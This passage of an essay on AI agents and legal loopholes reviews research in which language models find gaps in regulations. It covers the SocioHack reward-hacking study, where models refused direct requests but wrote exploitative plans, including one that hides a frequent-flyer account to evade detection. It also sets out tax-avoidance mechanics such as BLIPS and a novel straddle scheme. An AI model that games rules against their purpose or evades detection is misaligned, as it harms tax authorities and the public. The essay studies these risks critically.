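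The incident suggests a practical reason for restraint, though one case cannot show that using gaps leads agents to break laws. An agent that treats every limit as something to get past must judge correctly every time whether it is using a gap or breaking the law. If it instead respects the purpose of each limit, it will usually stop well short of a breach.

### Disagreement about purpose

Picciotto's objection applies especially to an agent that has to act on a law's purpose. If an agent had sided with the tax authorities against the Vesteys, they would have lost the chance to put their case to the courts, which mostly agreed with the family. Language models may also err in the other direction, since they tend to approve tax schemes too readily.

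An agent could, however, leave some such disputes to officials and judges by borrowing the threshold in Britain's general anti-abuse rule. It would decline to help only where nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as a reasonable use of the law. Payment in fine wine would fail that test, while the Vesteys' first move abroad might well pass. This approach would let some harmful schemes through, but it would also prevent the agent from imposing a doubtful reading of the law on people who have a good case.

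The threshold does not prevent one reading from spreading to every agent. *Law-Following AI* argues that if a single trial judge could change the interpretation that all agents follow, the judge's mistakes and peculiar views would have much larger effects than they do now. A developer's view of a statute's purpose would spread in the same way, though the developer lacks a judge's authority. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing the readings their agents rely on and correcting them when courts disagree.

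A harder problem is that some laws have bad purposes. People who live under a repressive government may depend on loopholes, for example to publish a banned opinion or leave the country. An agent that respected the purpose of a censorship law would be worse for them than one that followed only the law's wording. The moral argument for restraint avoids this result because it applies only to reasonably just laws made by reasonably just governments. But someone has to decide which laws those are, and the agent can no longer claim that it is just deferring to the legislature. It seems better to accept this limited moral judgement than to build agents that carry out the aims of every government.

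### Users who switch to another agent

An agent that respects the law's purpose is less useful to someone who wants to exploit a loophole, and that person may switch to another agent. *Law-Following AI* says that "every inherent law-following constraint is a tax on the principal's goals". It predicts healthy demand for agents willing to break the law, and there would surely be more for agents that only exploit loopholes. Open-weight models make switching easier, because anyone with suitable hardware can download them and train them to stop refusing. Human advisers have always faced a similar problem, since a client who hears "no" can try another firm.

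Restraint can still have some effect if only some of the public switches agents. In the factory example, the total cost per factory when agents decline is £600 if every owner accepts the refusal and £1,100 if every owner finds another agent. With disclosure, the total is £700. Disclosure therefore results in a lower total cost if more than a fifth of owners would respond to a refusal by switching, provided that enough owners stay with the restrained agent to alert the authority. When officials close the gap, they close it for every factory, including those whose agents kept quiet. As with open use of loopholes, disclosure would help less if each agent devised a different scheme.

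*Law-Following AI* suggests stronger measures against henchmen, such as chips that run only certified agents, or government agents that refuse to deal with uncertified ones. These measures would be hard to justify against agents that do nothing illegal. Anti-avoidance rules are a better fit, because they cancel a scheme's benefit whichever agent designed it. Governments could also set a common minimum standard for companies that sell tax agents, much as Circular 230 does for tax lawyers, so that careful companies would not lose customers to careless ones.

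Such a standard would work best on people who use whatever assistant comes with their phone or tax software. It would do little to stop a bank, which can adapt an open-weight model and pay lawyers to check the results.

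## Can AI models find loopholes that work?

Most households can't pay lawyers to reject an AI's bad ideas, as a bank can, so a lot depends on how often the loopholes an agent finds would work. Since 2025, researchers have tested models on simulated regulations, asked them to invent tax schemes, translated statutes into computer code and searched real regulations for mistakes.

### SocioHack

The broadest of these tests is SocioHack, which Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They noticed that regulations resemble the reward signals used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and shifts towards those that score well. Both set measurable targets, thresholds and exceptions but leave some of their authors' intentions unstated. Reinforcement learning often leads to reward hacking, so the team asked whether a model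 trained to score well under a set of regulations would find loopholes in them without being told to look.

SocioHack consists of 72 simulated rule systems. For the 32 historical systems, the researchers took real rules that had been amended to close loopholes, such as American rules on insider trading and bankruptcy, and removed the amendments. The amendments then served as the answer key. For the 20 synthetic systems, an AI model wrote new rules around familiar types of loophole, and people corrected them. The remaining 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic systems, set in invented worlds.

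The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model from 2025. It saw the rules, its role, the scoring system and any patches added so far. The simulation also had a list of possible actions and their effects, which the model could not see. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The model wrote a batch of plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched each plan to actions on the hidden list, worked out their consequences and gave the plan a score.
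3. A plan that broke a patch or made no sense earned a reward of zero. A valid plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank in the batch.
4. The training made plans with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The system wrote a patch against each successful loophole and added it to the rules for the next round.

Suppose the average reward in a batch is 1. A plan that breaks a patch earns 0, so the model becomes less likely to write plans like it. A valid plan that ranks halfway up and sets no record earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which equals the average and so has no effect on the model. If the top plan sets a record, it earns 1 + 1 = 2, and the model becomes more likely to write plans like it. The reward doesn't depend on the purpose of the rules, so this training pushes a model towards the behaviour of a purely loyal agent.

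After ten rounds, the model's plans had matched an average of 61.25% of the real patches in each historical system. 90.85% of the strategies it found in those systems matched at least one real patch. Four smaller open-weight models matched between 46% and 52% of the patches after the same training.

### A plan for cheap flights

One historical system deals with airline fares. The traveller scores one point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The airline can confiscate the frequent-flyer miles of anyone who breaks its contract.

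Airlines sometimes charge less for a trip with a connection than for a direct flight to the connecting city. For example, a direct ticket to Chicago might cost $300, while a ticket to Milwaukee with a change in Chicago costs $200. A traveller going to Chicago can buy the Milwaukee ticket and leave the airport in Chicago. This is called hidden-city ticketing, and here it would score 150 points.

Liu and colleagues print one of the model's plans in full. It recommends looking for hidden-city tickets, booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead, comparing fuel surcharges, taking only carry-on luggage and not linking a frequent-flyer account to unusual bookings. The luggage advice makes sense because the airline would send a checked bag on to Milwaukee. Not linking the account makes it harder for the airline to spot the pattern and take away the miles. Gemini 3 Flash, which also served as the judge,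 matched this one plan to nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

The plan is good advice for someone who only wants a cheap flight, but much of it is not creative compliance. Booking early is ordinary shopping. Airline contracts now commonly forbid hidden-city tickets, although the researchers had removed the specific bans from the simulation. Even so, leaving an account number off the booking is closer to evasion, because there is little reason to do it unless the airline might treat the trip as a breach. SocioHack's count of "compliant" strategies therefore includes some that would break a contract in real life.

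### How much the scores prove

The airline plan also suggests that the scores are so high because a plan can mention several tricks at once and get credit for all of them. In the average historical system, the first successful plan alone matched 44% of the real patches. Human reviewers agreed with the AI judge on 93 of 100 sampled matches, but Liu and colleagues accept that the judge may give broad plans too much credit.

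Another weakness is that the plans were tested in a simulation. Gemini decided which actions each plan contained, and human reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of its decisions. But the researchers had fixed the effects of those actions in advance, using a simplified description, so a plan that succeeded in the simulation could fail against a real airline or regulator.

Training also made less difference than one might expect. Without training, the same model matched 53.75% of the historical patches when it wrote as many plans as the trained model. On the fictional rules, the untrained model matched 60.60% of the patches, compared with 52.10% for the trained one. Training on the historical rules helped more. The best version of the model trained that way beat the one trained on the fictional rules by more than 15 points, although picking the best of several versions inflates the result.

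The small effect of training weakens the paper's claim that reinforcement learning produces loophole hunting. But loyal agents are still a concern, because an ordinary model can find about half of these gaps if someone asks it for high-scoring plans and lets it try often enough.

The model may also have remembered loopholes rather than discovered them. In the United States, a company can apply to sell a generic version of a drug before the original's patents expire. If the patent owner sues, the regulator normally has to wait up to 30 months before approving the generic. Drug companies obtained several of these delays in a row until Congress limited them to one per application in 2003.

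In SocioHack's drug patent system, the first patch closed this same gap. The next patches restricted payments to generic companies for staying off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches limited "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug with newer patents. Congress has considered banning this but has not done so. Liu and colleagues point out that the patches follow the order of the real reforms. But a model that had read about drug patents could produce the same order from memory, since people have had longer to write about the older loopholes.

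The fictional rules are a better test because no newspaper has discussed them. The untrained model scored higher on them than on the real rules, so memory of particular cases cannot fully explain its performance. But its pretraining data probably included similar types of loophole, and a rule system with one planted gap is easier to search than a real tax code.

About an eighth of the distinct strategies in the historical systems matched no known patch. Some may be new loopholes, and others may be mistakes. An AI judge rated how feasible the strategies were, but its ratings are weak evidence that any of the new ones would work.

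### Patches, penalties and refusals

The researchers extended the training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems, adding patches all the way through:

| Rule system | Different loopholes found | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Real patches matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |
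| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout, although later ones tended to score less. In the drug patent and credit card systems, it often adapted the same basic trick to the wording of the patch. Many patches banned the visible way of scoring points but not the underlying mechanism, much like the rule that led to bonuses in fine wine.

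Liu and colleagues conclude that finding and patching loopholes becomes an endless contest, but their figures are more mixed. By the last round, the share of plans that passed had fallen to zero in four of the five systems and to 17% in the airline one. The patches may have closed most of the loopholes, or they may have become so numerous that hardly any plan, even an honest one, could satisfy them all. Results also vary between runs. The long airline run matched only seven of the ten amendments, fewer than the single plan for cheap flights did.

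Larger penalties made little difference to which loopholes the model found. The researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20, which raised the penalty for a suspended social media account, for example, from 100 points to 2,000. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of the historical ones. This result is only about finding loopholes, and a person facing a penalty 20 times as large might well decide not to use one.

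Making the model's writing less random during training helped somewhat. In three systems, it cut the share of real patches matched from 70% to 57%, but it did so by making the search less varied. Other training adjustments had little effect.

The models' own safeguards did not help much either. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused to write a plan that would score well, though these plans exploited the same kinds of gap. When the trained model reviewed its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It did better when a plan contained obvious legal or ethical warning signs, and worse when the loophole depended on an ambiguous procedure or on how several rules interacted.

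This is a problem for the proposal that agents should decline to defeat a law's purpose, since an agent cannot decline a scheme it does not recognise. However, the team did not test the leading companies' closed models, which may be better at judging their own plans.

### Thirty-six tax schemes

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests models on real tax law, with an expert marking the answers. It uses 36 known American schemes for reducing tax. Twenty-nine came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, and the others came from court cases, an IRS news release and flaws in the 2017 tax law. Public descriptions leave out many details, partly to avoid giving people instructions, so a tax expert spent at least nine hours on each scheme working out the exact steps.

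In one scheme, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The scheme aims to give an American taxpayer the $80 loss while the foreigner keeps property worth $20. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust. Later, the American gets the sole power to take the property of a smaller trust within it, which can make the American the smaller trust's owner for tax purposes. The researchers also wrote a sabotaged version of each scheme that could not work. In the sabotaged version of this scheme, the foreigner gets that power instead, so the American has no loss to claim.

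The models judged the schemes by two standards. A scheme was "viable" if it had a reasonable basis in law, even if it might lose in court, and "correct" if the law really allowed it. The table shows how many of the 36 schemes each model accepted when it did not have the expert's analysis:

| Model | Real schemes judged viable | Sabotaged schemes judged viable | Real schemes judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
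| OpenAI o3 | 35 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 | 26 |

A tax expert would have rejected every sabotaged scheme, but even the best model accepted a third of them. The models tended to assume facts that would make a broken scheme work. The researchers had kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until the first three models stopped accepting them, so the fact that those models judged none of the sabotaged schemes "correct" shows very little.

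The researchers also asked two models to design schemes. Each prompt contained the background facts, the goal and the legal texts behind one of the known schemes, but none of its steps. The expert gave full marks to any scheme that worked under those texts, met the goal and made basic commercial sense, even if it differed from the original. OpenAI's o1-preview earned full marks on 11 of 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7.

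These results could overstate or understate what current agents can do. The prompts made the task much easier by supplying the few provisions that contained a gap, out of hundreds of thousands of pages of American tax law. But both models are from 2024 and several generations old.

Memory seems to matter less here than in SocioHack. The models could have earned full marks by repeating the 36 schemes from memory, but they failed on more than two-thirds of them. In another task, newer models had to fill in one missing step of a known scheme, and even the best model gave a step equivalent to the original only slightly more than half the time.

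### A scheme that nobody had published

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources and found nothing like it. Their article for tax professionals, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), describes it as the first such scheme to be publicly disclosed, as far as they know.

The scheme uses a common trust fund, in which a bank pools money that it manages for several trusts. The participants report the fund's gains and losses on their own tax returns. The fund buys a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose that each side moves by $100,000 and that the taxpayer owns 80% of the fund:

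1. The fund sells the losing side. The taxpayer reports 80% of the loss, or $80,000, and the other participants report $20,000.
2. The others put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share of the fund to 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year, but in a new accounting period for the fund, it sells the winning side. The taxpayer reports 20% of the gain, or $20,000, and the others report $80,000.

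The fund has made nothing on the straddle, but the taxpayer can deduct a net loss of $60,000. The other participants report a net gain of $60,000, so the scheme would suit them if they pay little or no tax. Congress has restricted straddles to stop people from claiming the loss in one year and postponing the gain to the next. This scheme avoids those restrictions because the fund sells both sides in the same year.

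The expert gave the scheme full marks, meaning it works under the legal texts in the prompt. But a court could also apply the economic substance test, and the scheme looks vulnerable to it. If the others pay a fair price for their larger share, the taxpayer is no poorer despite the $60,000 loss, much like the paper loss in *Ramsay*. Still, the model combined known provisions into a scheme that an expert found convincing, which is work that human advisers charge a lot for.

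### Inventing schemes and checking them

A household with no tax lawyer needs an agent that can also tell good schemes from bad ones. When newer models graded the invented schemes, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's. The correlation was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 means two graders rank the schemes in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Claude graded half the schemes higher than the expert did.

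A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that an agent invents 36 schemes, of which 11 work, and that o3 then checks whether they are viable. If it accepts 35 in 36 of the working schemes and 12 in 36 of the broken ones, as in the table, the number that pass is about

11 × 35/36 + 25 × 12/36 = 10.7 + 8.3 = 19.

Only about 56% of the schemes that reach the household would work, or about 44% with Claude Sonnet 4's error rate. These numbers are only illustrative, because a scheme that fails by accident may be easier or harder to spot than a sabotaged one. Still, it seems that agents of that generation could have misled many of their users.

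Checking may improve quickly as models get better. In these tests, the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rejected far more sabotaged schemes than Llama, an older type of model.

### Searching law as computer code

Another approach uses formal logic for the checking. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated parts of several countries' tax and company law into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. For example, a rule might allow a tax deduction only if a company is based in Ireland, is not managed from Ireland and is a holding company. A program can check such conditions exactly, without assuming convenient facts.

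The test case was a multinational that owns a patent and earns $700 million a year in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. The program could create subsidiaries, license the patent from one company to another or transfer its ownership. It tried many sequences of these steps, calculated the tax under each resulting corporate structure, and spent more time on the sequences that looked profitable.

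The researchers then compared structures that did business in all four countries. These structures all earn the same amount before tax, so their after-tax profits would be almost the same if the tax system ignored legal form. But when the researchers ranked the structures by after-tax profit, they found sudden jumps. A jump suggests that the structures above it use a tax scheme that those below it do not.

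The most profitable group of structures used two Dutch tax provisions about fourteen times as often as the next group. A second program then looked for what the profitable structures had in common. It found the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the rest of the corporate group.

The result shows that a program can find a complicated scheme by search alone, without having read about it. But the researchers already knew the scheme when they chose which laws to translate into code, so the program never had to search a whole tax code. Translation was the main bottleneck, and Fratrič and colleagues found that even larger language models were not good enough at it.

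Language models and formal logic may work better together. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used language models to translate parts of the American tax code into Prolog and look for contradictions. On its own, GPT-4o (2024) succeeded with only one of three prompting methods.

Scott Shapiro, a professor at Yale Law School, became interested in such tools through a course he taught with the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac. In *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026), an essay for *Lawfare*, he recalls her lecture on theorem provers, which check logical proofs, and model checkers, which search for ways a system could reach a forbidden state. Microsoft used a model checker to find bugs in device drivers before the drivers shipped. Such bugs were a common cause of Windows crashes.

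For a tax code, the forbidden state might be a profitable company that owes no tax. The tool would look for a series of legal steps that leads to that state. If it searched every possibility and found none, that would prove that the coded rules had no such loophole. A language model's failure to find a loophole would not prove this, because the model may have missed one.

However, the proof would cover only the coded version of the law. To write a word like "reasonable" in code, someone has to decide what it means, and a court may decide differently. The method should therefore work best on texts that already consist mostly of definitions, limits and exceptions. Notes on an interview with Shapiro in *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* discuss loan agreements, which often have this structure. In 2016, the clothing company J.Crew combined several exceptions in a loan agreement to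 move valuable trademarks into a subsidiary that its lenders could not reach.

### Void rules in German regulations

Felix Ringe and Linus Folkerts, the German researchers whom Schneier cites, searched real law. As they explain in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* (2026), the German parliament often passes statutes that let the government fill in the details by regulation. The constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorises it, and any part that the cited provision does not cover is void.

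Germany has an expert council that advises the government on which diseases count as work-related. In July 2026, the government amended a regulation to keep most of the council's working papers confidential, even after its discussions end. The amendment cited subsection 1 of the relevant statute, which lets the government list diseases, but the power to make rules about the council is in subsection 1a. Ringe and Folkerts conclude that the confidentiality clause may be void. If so, someone who wanted to see the papers could argue that officials cannot use the clause to refuse access.

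The government could reply that subsection 1a requires it to set out the details of the council "in the regulation under subsection 1", so a court might accept a citation of subsection 1 as close enough. The researchers found a real mismatch in the text, but it is not certain that anyone could use it.

Language models are well suited to this kind of search, which requires comparing thousands of clauses with the provisions they cite. The comparison is tedious for a person, but a lawyer can check each result fairly quickly. Ringe and Folkerts report finding "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities in German law, and they published only those they thought would cause no serious harm. Schneier describes such work as still in its early stages.

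The researchers' point that courts absorb most exploits fits the tax cases. It may be less true of missing citations, because the constitution requires the citation, and a judge who enforces that requirement helps the person who found the mistake. However, the government could reissue the clause with the right citation.

A list of successes does not show how many false leads the models produced. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) counted failures too. Lawyers made small changes to real statutes, each creating a serious flaw. In one case, slightly narrower definitions made a range of harmful conduct legal. Six models from 2025 received relevant excerpts of the original and altered texts and had to identify the flaw and explain its consequences. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, and the others between 1.85% and 6.67%.

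These scores are far lower than SocioHack's, mainly because the tasks differ. Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one answer to each puzzle, so a model that found a different flaw got no credit. In SocioHack, a model could make many attempts, learn from its scores and match any of several patches. An agent looking for a tax saving is in a similar position because any gap that works is enough, whereas a legislature checking its own bill has to find nearly all the gaps.

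### Gaps, arguable positions and schemes that survive in court

A loophole that an agent reports may be only a gap in a text. To be an arguable position, it also needs a reasonable basis in law, and to survive in court, it must persuade a judge. Bowater's five sales survived in court, but Liberty Global's plan persuaded only one of three appeal judges.

SocioHack and the German collection mostly provide evidence about gaps in the rules. The tax schemes that earned full marks come closer to arguable positions, because an expert had checked them against the law. None of these studies put an AI's scheme before a judge, so they don't show how many would win.

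For a household claiming $800, the difference may hardly matter in practice, because the tax authority will probably never examine the claim. A large company has to expect a challenge, but even it does not need a scheme that will probably win. Suppose that a scheme would save *T* in tax and has a chance *s* of surviving in court. If it fails, the company must pay the tax it owed anyway plus a 20% penalty. Leaving out fees, interest and damage to its reputation, the company expects to gain if

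*s* × *T* > (1 − *s*) × 0.2*T*,

which is true when *s* is above one in six. With a 40% penalty, *s* has to be above two in seven, or about 29%.

Finding such schemes could be cheap for a company with good lawyers. If an expert charges $1,000 an hour and takes nine hours to check each scheme, each one that passes would cost about $29,000 at o1-preview's success rate of 11 in 36. Few households could justify that expense, but they could copy a scheme that someone else had already paid to check.

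## Did the cost of advice keep loophole use down?

If high fees kept most people from using loopholes, use should spread when avoidance becomes cheaper or easier to buy. Firms have made it so several times since the 1990s, and use did spread, though mostly to a small part of the population. Studies of companies and households suggest that fees are only one obstacle. Effort and inattention may hold people back at least as much, and an AI agent would reduce those too.

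### Tax shelters sold as finished products

Rich Americans who wanted to pay less tax used to go to an adviser, who designed a plan for their circumstances. In the late 1990s, large accounting firms began to design tax shelters first and look for buyers afterwards. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) documents this change at KPMG, which told investigators that it had more than 500 "active tax products" to offer to multiple clients.

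One product, BLIPS, created a tax loss out of a loan. For a client who wanted a loss of $20 million, it worked roughly as follows:

1. A bank lent the client $50 million at an interest rate far above the market rate, and paid the client a further $20 million in return for the extra interest.
2. The client put the $70 million into a partnership, which took over the loan.
3. The client claimed that the partnership had taken over a debt of only $50 million, so the other $20 million counted as the client's own investment.
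4. A few months later the client left the partnership, the bank got its money back, and the client claimed to have lost the $20 million.

Someone who needed a larger loss could take a larger premium, and the rest of the design stayed the same. KPMG gave the investigators these figures for four of its products:

| Product | Years sold | Buyers | KPMG's fees | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 1996–1999 | 80 people | $17 million | $210,000 |
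| OPIS | 1998–1999 | 111 people | $28 million | $250,000 |
| BLIPS | 1999–2000 | 186 people | $53 million | $280,000 |
| SC2 | 2000–2001 | 58 companies | $26 million | $450,000 |

Other documents suggest that the fees were higher, perhaps $80 million for BLIPS alone. Even so, they were low compared with the savings. BLIPS cut the federal tax of 169 buyers by $1.4 billion, or about $8.3 million each. KPMG's reported fee was roughly 3% of the savings, although the participating banks and law firms also charged fees.

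Estimates of the total cost of such shelters are rough. Senator Norm Coleman, who chaired the subcommittee, cited an official figure of $11 billion to $15 billion a year for 1993 to 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*. Accounting Today's *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny* reports his own estimate of $33 billion to $85 billion in all for the types that accounting firms promoted.

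Standard designs made each sale cheaper, but KPMG also worked hard to find buyers. It used telemarketing, searched confidential client data for likely customers and gave its tax staff revenue targets. After hearing about these methods, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that taxpayers might otherwise have been "unable, unlikely or unwilling" to use the shelters. An AI agent could do some of the same selling just by mentioning a scheme while it prepares someone's tax return.

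These shelters are imperfect evidence about lawful loopholes. KPMG at first said they were not illegal, but in 2005 it admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. The buyers were also very rich, because a $280,000 shelter makes sense only for someone who expects to save far more than that in tax.

### Loan schemes for contractors

British loan schemes reached people much further down the income scale. They grew out of trusts that large accounting firms designed in the 1990s to help companies pay bonuses free of tax. In 2000 Britain introduced complicated rules, known as IR35, that taxed many contractors more like employees. From about 2005, promoters repackaged the trusts for contractors who wanted to avoid those rules, according to *Independent Loan Charge Review 2025*, a report for the British government (McCann, 2025). The schemes later spread to agency workers in hospitals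 and social care.

Suppose a client paid £1,000 for a week of a contractor's work. The money went to an umbrella company, which employed the contractor on paper. The company might keep £150 as its fee, pay the contractor £250 as a wage close to the legal minimum, and "lend" the contractor the remaining £600. Hardly anyone expected to repay these loans, but the promoters claimed that the money was tax-free because it was a loan. Many schemes offered contractors take-home pay of more than 80% of the contract's value.

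Promoters typically charged 15–20% for this kind of advice, so a contractor with £50,000 of work would have paid £7,500 to £10,000 a year. But the fee came out of each payment, so nobody had to pay in advance, and many promoters also offered to prepare the tax return and handle any inquiry. After the fee, some lower-paid users were barely better off than if they had paid their tax normally. Employment agencies introduced many of these workers to the schemes, and the workers may have joined mainly because it was the easiest way to get paid.

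This is good evidence that ordinary workers will use an avoidance scheme if someone else arranges it. An agent could remove the promoter's fee, which would make an effective scheme much more attractive. Still, the government later pursued only about 45,000 people, or about 0.15% of Britain's roughly 30 million income tax payers. The schemes suited people who worked through intermediaries, and an employee on an ordinary payroll could not have joined without the employer's help. An agent could not remove that obstacle by itself.

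The schemes ended badly for many of their users. In a 2017 case about Rangers Football Club, the Supreme Court held that money an employer paid into such a trust was taxable pay. Parliament also created a tax, the loan charge, to recover money from past users. By 2025, around 32,000 people still had unresolved cases, with an estimated £1.7 billion at stake. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, has counted around 37,000 people with debts outstanding. The median debt was £21,000, and the debtors' median income was £50,000. About 10,700 people owed less than £10,000, while the top 1% owed 19% of the money.

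Ten people had taken their own lives, wholly or partly because of the stress. A campaigner for the users told Computer Weekly that many would still face bills they couldn't afford and that more bankruptcies were likely. The promoters had made large profits.

McCann concludes that many fewer people would have joined the schemes if the promoters and the tax authority had explained the risks properly. The schemes therefore spread partly because of bad advice. A good agent would have warned its users that the courts or Parliament might step in, and a law-abiding one should have refused to arrange the later schemes, some of which had hardly any legal basis. But an agent that confidently gave wrong advice could cause similar trouble for many more people, even without a dishonest promoter.

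### Software that harvests losses

Automated tax-loss harvesting is probably the closest precedent for a cheap AI agent. Suppose an investor buys an American share fund for $10,000 and its value falls to $8,000. She sells it and immediately buys a similar fund that follows a different index. She still has money in much the same companies, but she can deduct the $2,000 loss from other gains. At a tax rate of 15%, she saves $300.

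Most of this saving comes from paying the tax later. For tax purposes the new fund cost her $8,000, so if it recovers to $10,000 and she sells it, she pays the $300 after all. If she has invested the $300 at 5% a year for ten years by then, it has grown to about $489, which leaves her $189 ahead before any tax on that growth. She does better if she never sells, since under American law the gain is never taxed if she still holds the fund when she dies and leaves it to her heirs.

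Congress has limited tax-loss harvesting. Under the wash sale rule, investors cannot deduct a loss if they buy a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Buying a fund that is similar but not substantially identical follows the wording of this rule, though critics can fairly question whether it respects the rule's purpose. However, the IRS has long tolerated ordinary harvesting.

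Tax-loss harvesting used to be a service for wealthy clients, because somebody had to watch each account for losses and choose replacement investments. The online investment firm Wealthfront automated the work in 2012, at first for accounts of at least $100,000. Within a few years it offered the service to all its taxable accounts, with a $500 minimum and a yearly fee of 0.25%, or $25 on a $10,000 account. Its competitor Betterment made a similar change. Once customers switched the service on, they did not have to understand the wash sale rule or decide on each trade.

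The software also made mistakes on a large scale. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Wealthfront $250,000, partly for falsely telling clients that it watched for wash sales. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the service.

This case supports the idea that people of modest wealth will use a tax strategy once software does the work for them. But tax-loss harvesting carries little legal risk and few people think it shameful, so we can't infer from it how the same people would react to a more aggressive scheme. Harvesting also doesn't help a household whose savings are all in a pension or a home.

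### The long-short version

Hedge funds have developed a more powerful kind of harvesting. Suppose that an investor with $100,000 borrows enough to hold $150,000 of shares. She also sells another $50,000 of shares short, which means she borrows and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less. If every price rises by 10%, her own shares gain $15,000 and her short positions lose $5,000, so she is $10,000 richer. She then closes the losing positions and opens similar ones. She reports a $5,000 loss on her tax return, while the $15,000 gain remains untaxed until she sells her shares. If prices fall instead, she can sell the shares that lost value and keep the short positions that made money.

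AQR Capital Management, a large hedge fund firm, helped popularize this approach. Hedgeweek's *IRS signals potential crackdown on AQR-linked tax-aware trading strategy* gives an industry estimate that such strategies attracted more than $150 billion in three years. Most of these strategies produce capital losses, which mainly reduce tax on capital gains. But AQR's Delphi Plus fund uses derivatives to produce ordinary losses, which can reduce tax on a salary.

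*AQR's $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026) lists several techniques that the IRS has questioned in tax-aware funds. In one, a fund makes several currency bets on the same day and chooses capital treatment only for those that win. If one bet gains $100,000 and the opposite bet loses $100,000, an investor who pays 25% on the capital gain and saves 37% on the ordinary loss is $12,000 better off after tax.

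In September 2026 the IRS called some of these trades potentially abusive and said it planned guidance, which could apply retroactively. But it said broad strategies based on shares could be consistent with established ways of managing tax. AQR replies that its strategies aim mainly at investment returns and only build in tax efficiency.

The warning and the price have not deterred investors so far. Hedgeweek's *AQR’s tax-efficient hedge fund strategy faces US Treasury scrutiny* reports that Delphi Plus had grown to $7.6 billion, after more than doubling in the first nine months of 2026. AQR also introduced a share class with a 25% performance fee, up from a previous maximum of 20%. Fees evidently don't hold these investors back, so cheaper advice would probably change their behaviour less than it would change ordinary households' behaviour.

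Another product lets investors replace shares that have risen in value without paying tax on the gain. They put the shares into a new exchange-traded fund, whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. A bank then gives the fund the assets it is meant to hold and takes the investors' old shares in return. *IRS targets 351 ETF conversions in new guidance on tax strategies* (Almazora, 2026) cites a count of more than 100 funds started with investors' existing holdings since 2021, worth over $20 billion at launch, though not all of them made such a swap. *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies* (Speck, 2026) describes the version that the IRS ruled taxable as the one with the lowest friction.

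These products require a willing bank or broker as well as advice. An agent can explain a long-short strategy for a few dollars, but an investor cannot hold the portfolio without a firm that will lend money and shares. Almazora notes that some of the firms that hold investors' assets have tightened access to long-short accounts.

### Companies that pay more tax than they need to

Large companies can easily afford good tax advice, so high fees cannot explain why many of them avoid so little tax. Weisbach called this the "undersheltering puzzle" in 2002. In *Long-Run Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2008), Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew studied 2,077 American companies over ten years. About a quarter of them paid less than 20% of their profits in tax, while the average was about 30%.

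Reputation is the usual explanation for why companies turn down tax strategies. Graham, Hanlon and colleagues surveyed nearly 600 corporate tax executives for *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance* (2014), and 69% rated reputation as important in deciding against a strategy. But in *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance* (2014), Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock examined 118 companies that the press or the authorities had publicly linked to tax shelters, and found little sign of reputational damage. The companies did not lose significant sales, their chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs, and they did not cut back on tax avoidance afterwards.

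The two findings are compatible if the companies with the most to lose never used shelters. A brand that depends on public goodwill may avoid them, while a little-known manufacturer uses them and suffers no harm. Most of the 118 companies in the study would then be ones that had little reason to worry.

The survey also offers a less obvious explanation. In 84% of the publicly traded companies, top managers cared at least as much about the tax rate in the published accounts as about the cash paid in tax. A scheme that only postpones tax saves cash but usually leaves that rate unchanged, so managers may see little point in it.

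An AI agent would not remove either obstacle for a large company. But households don't face these obstacles, so the undersheltering puzzle gives little reason to expect restraint from them.

### People who would rather pay

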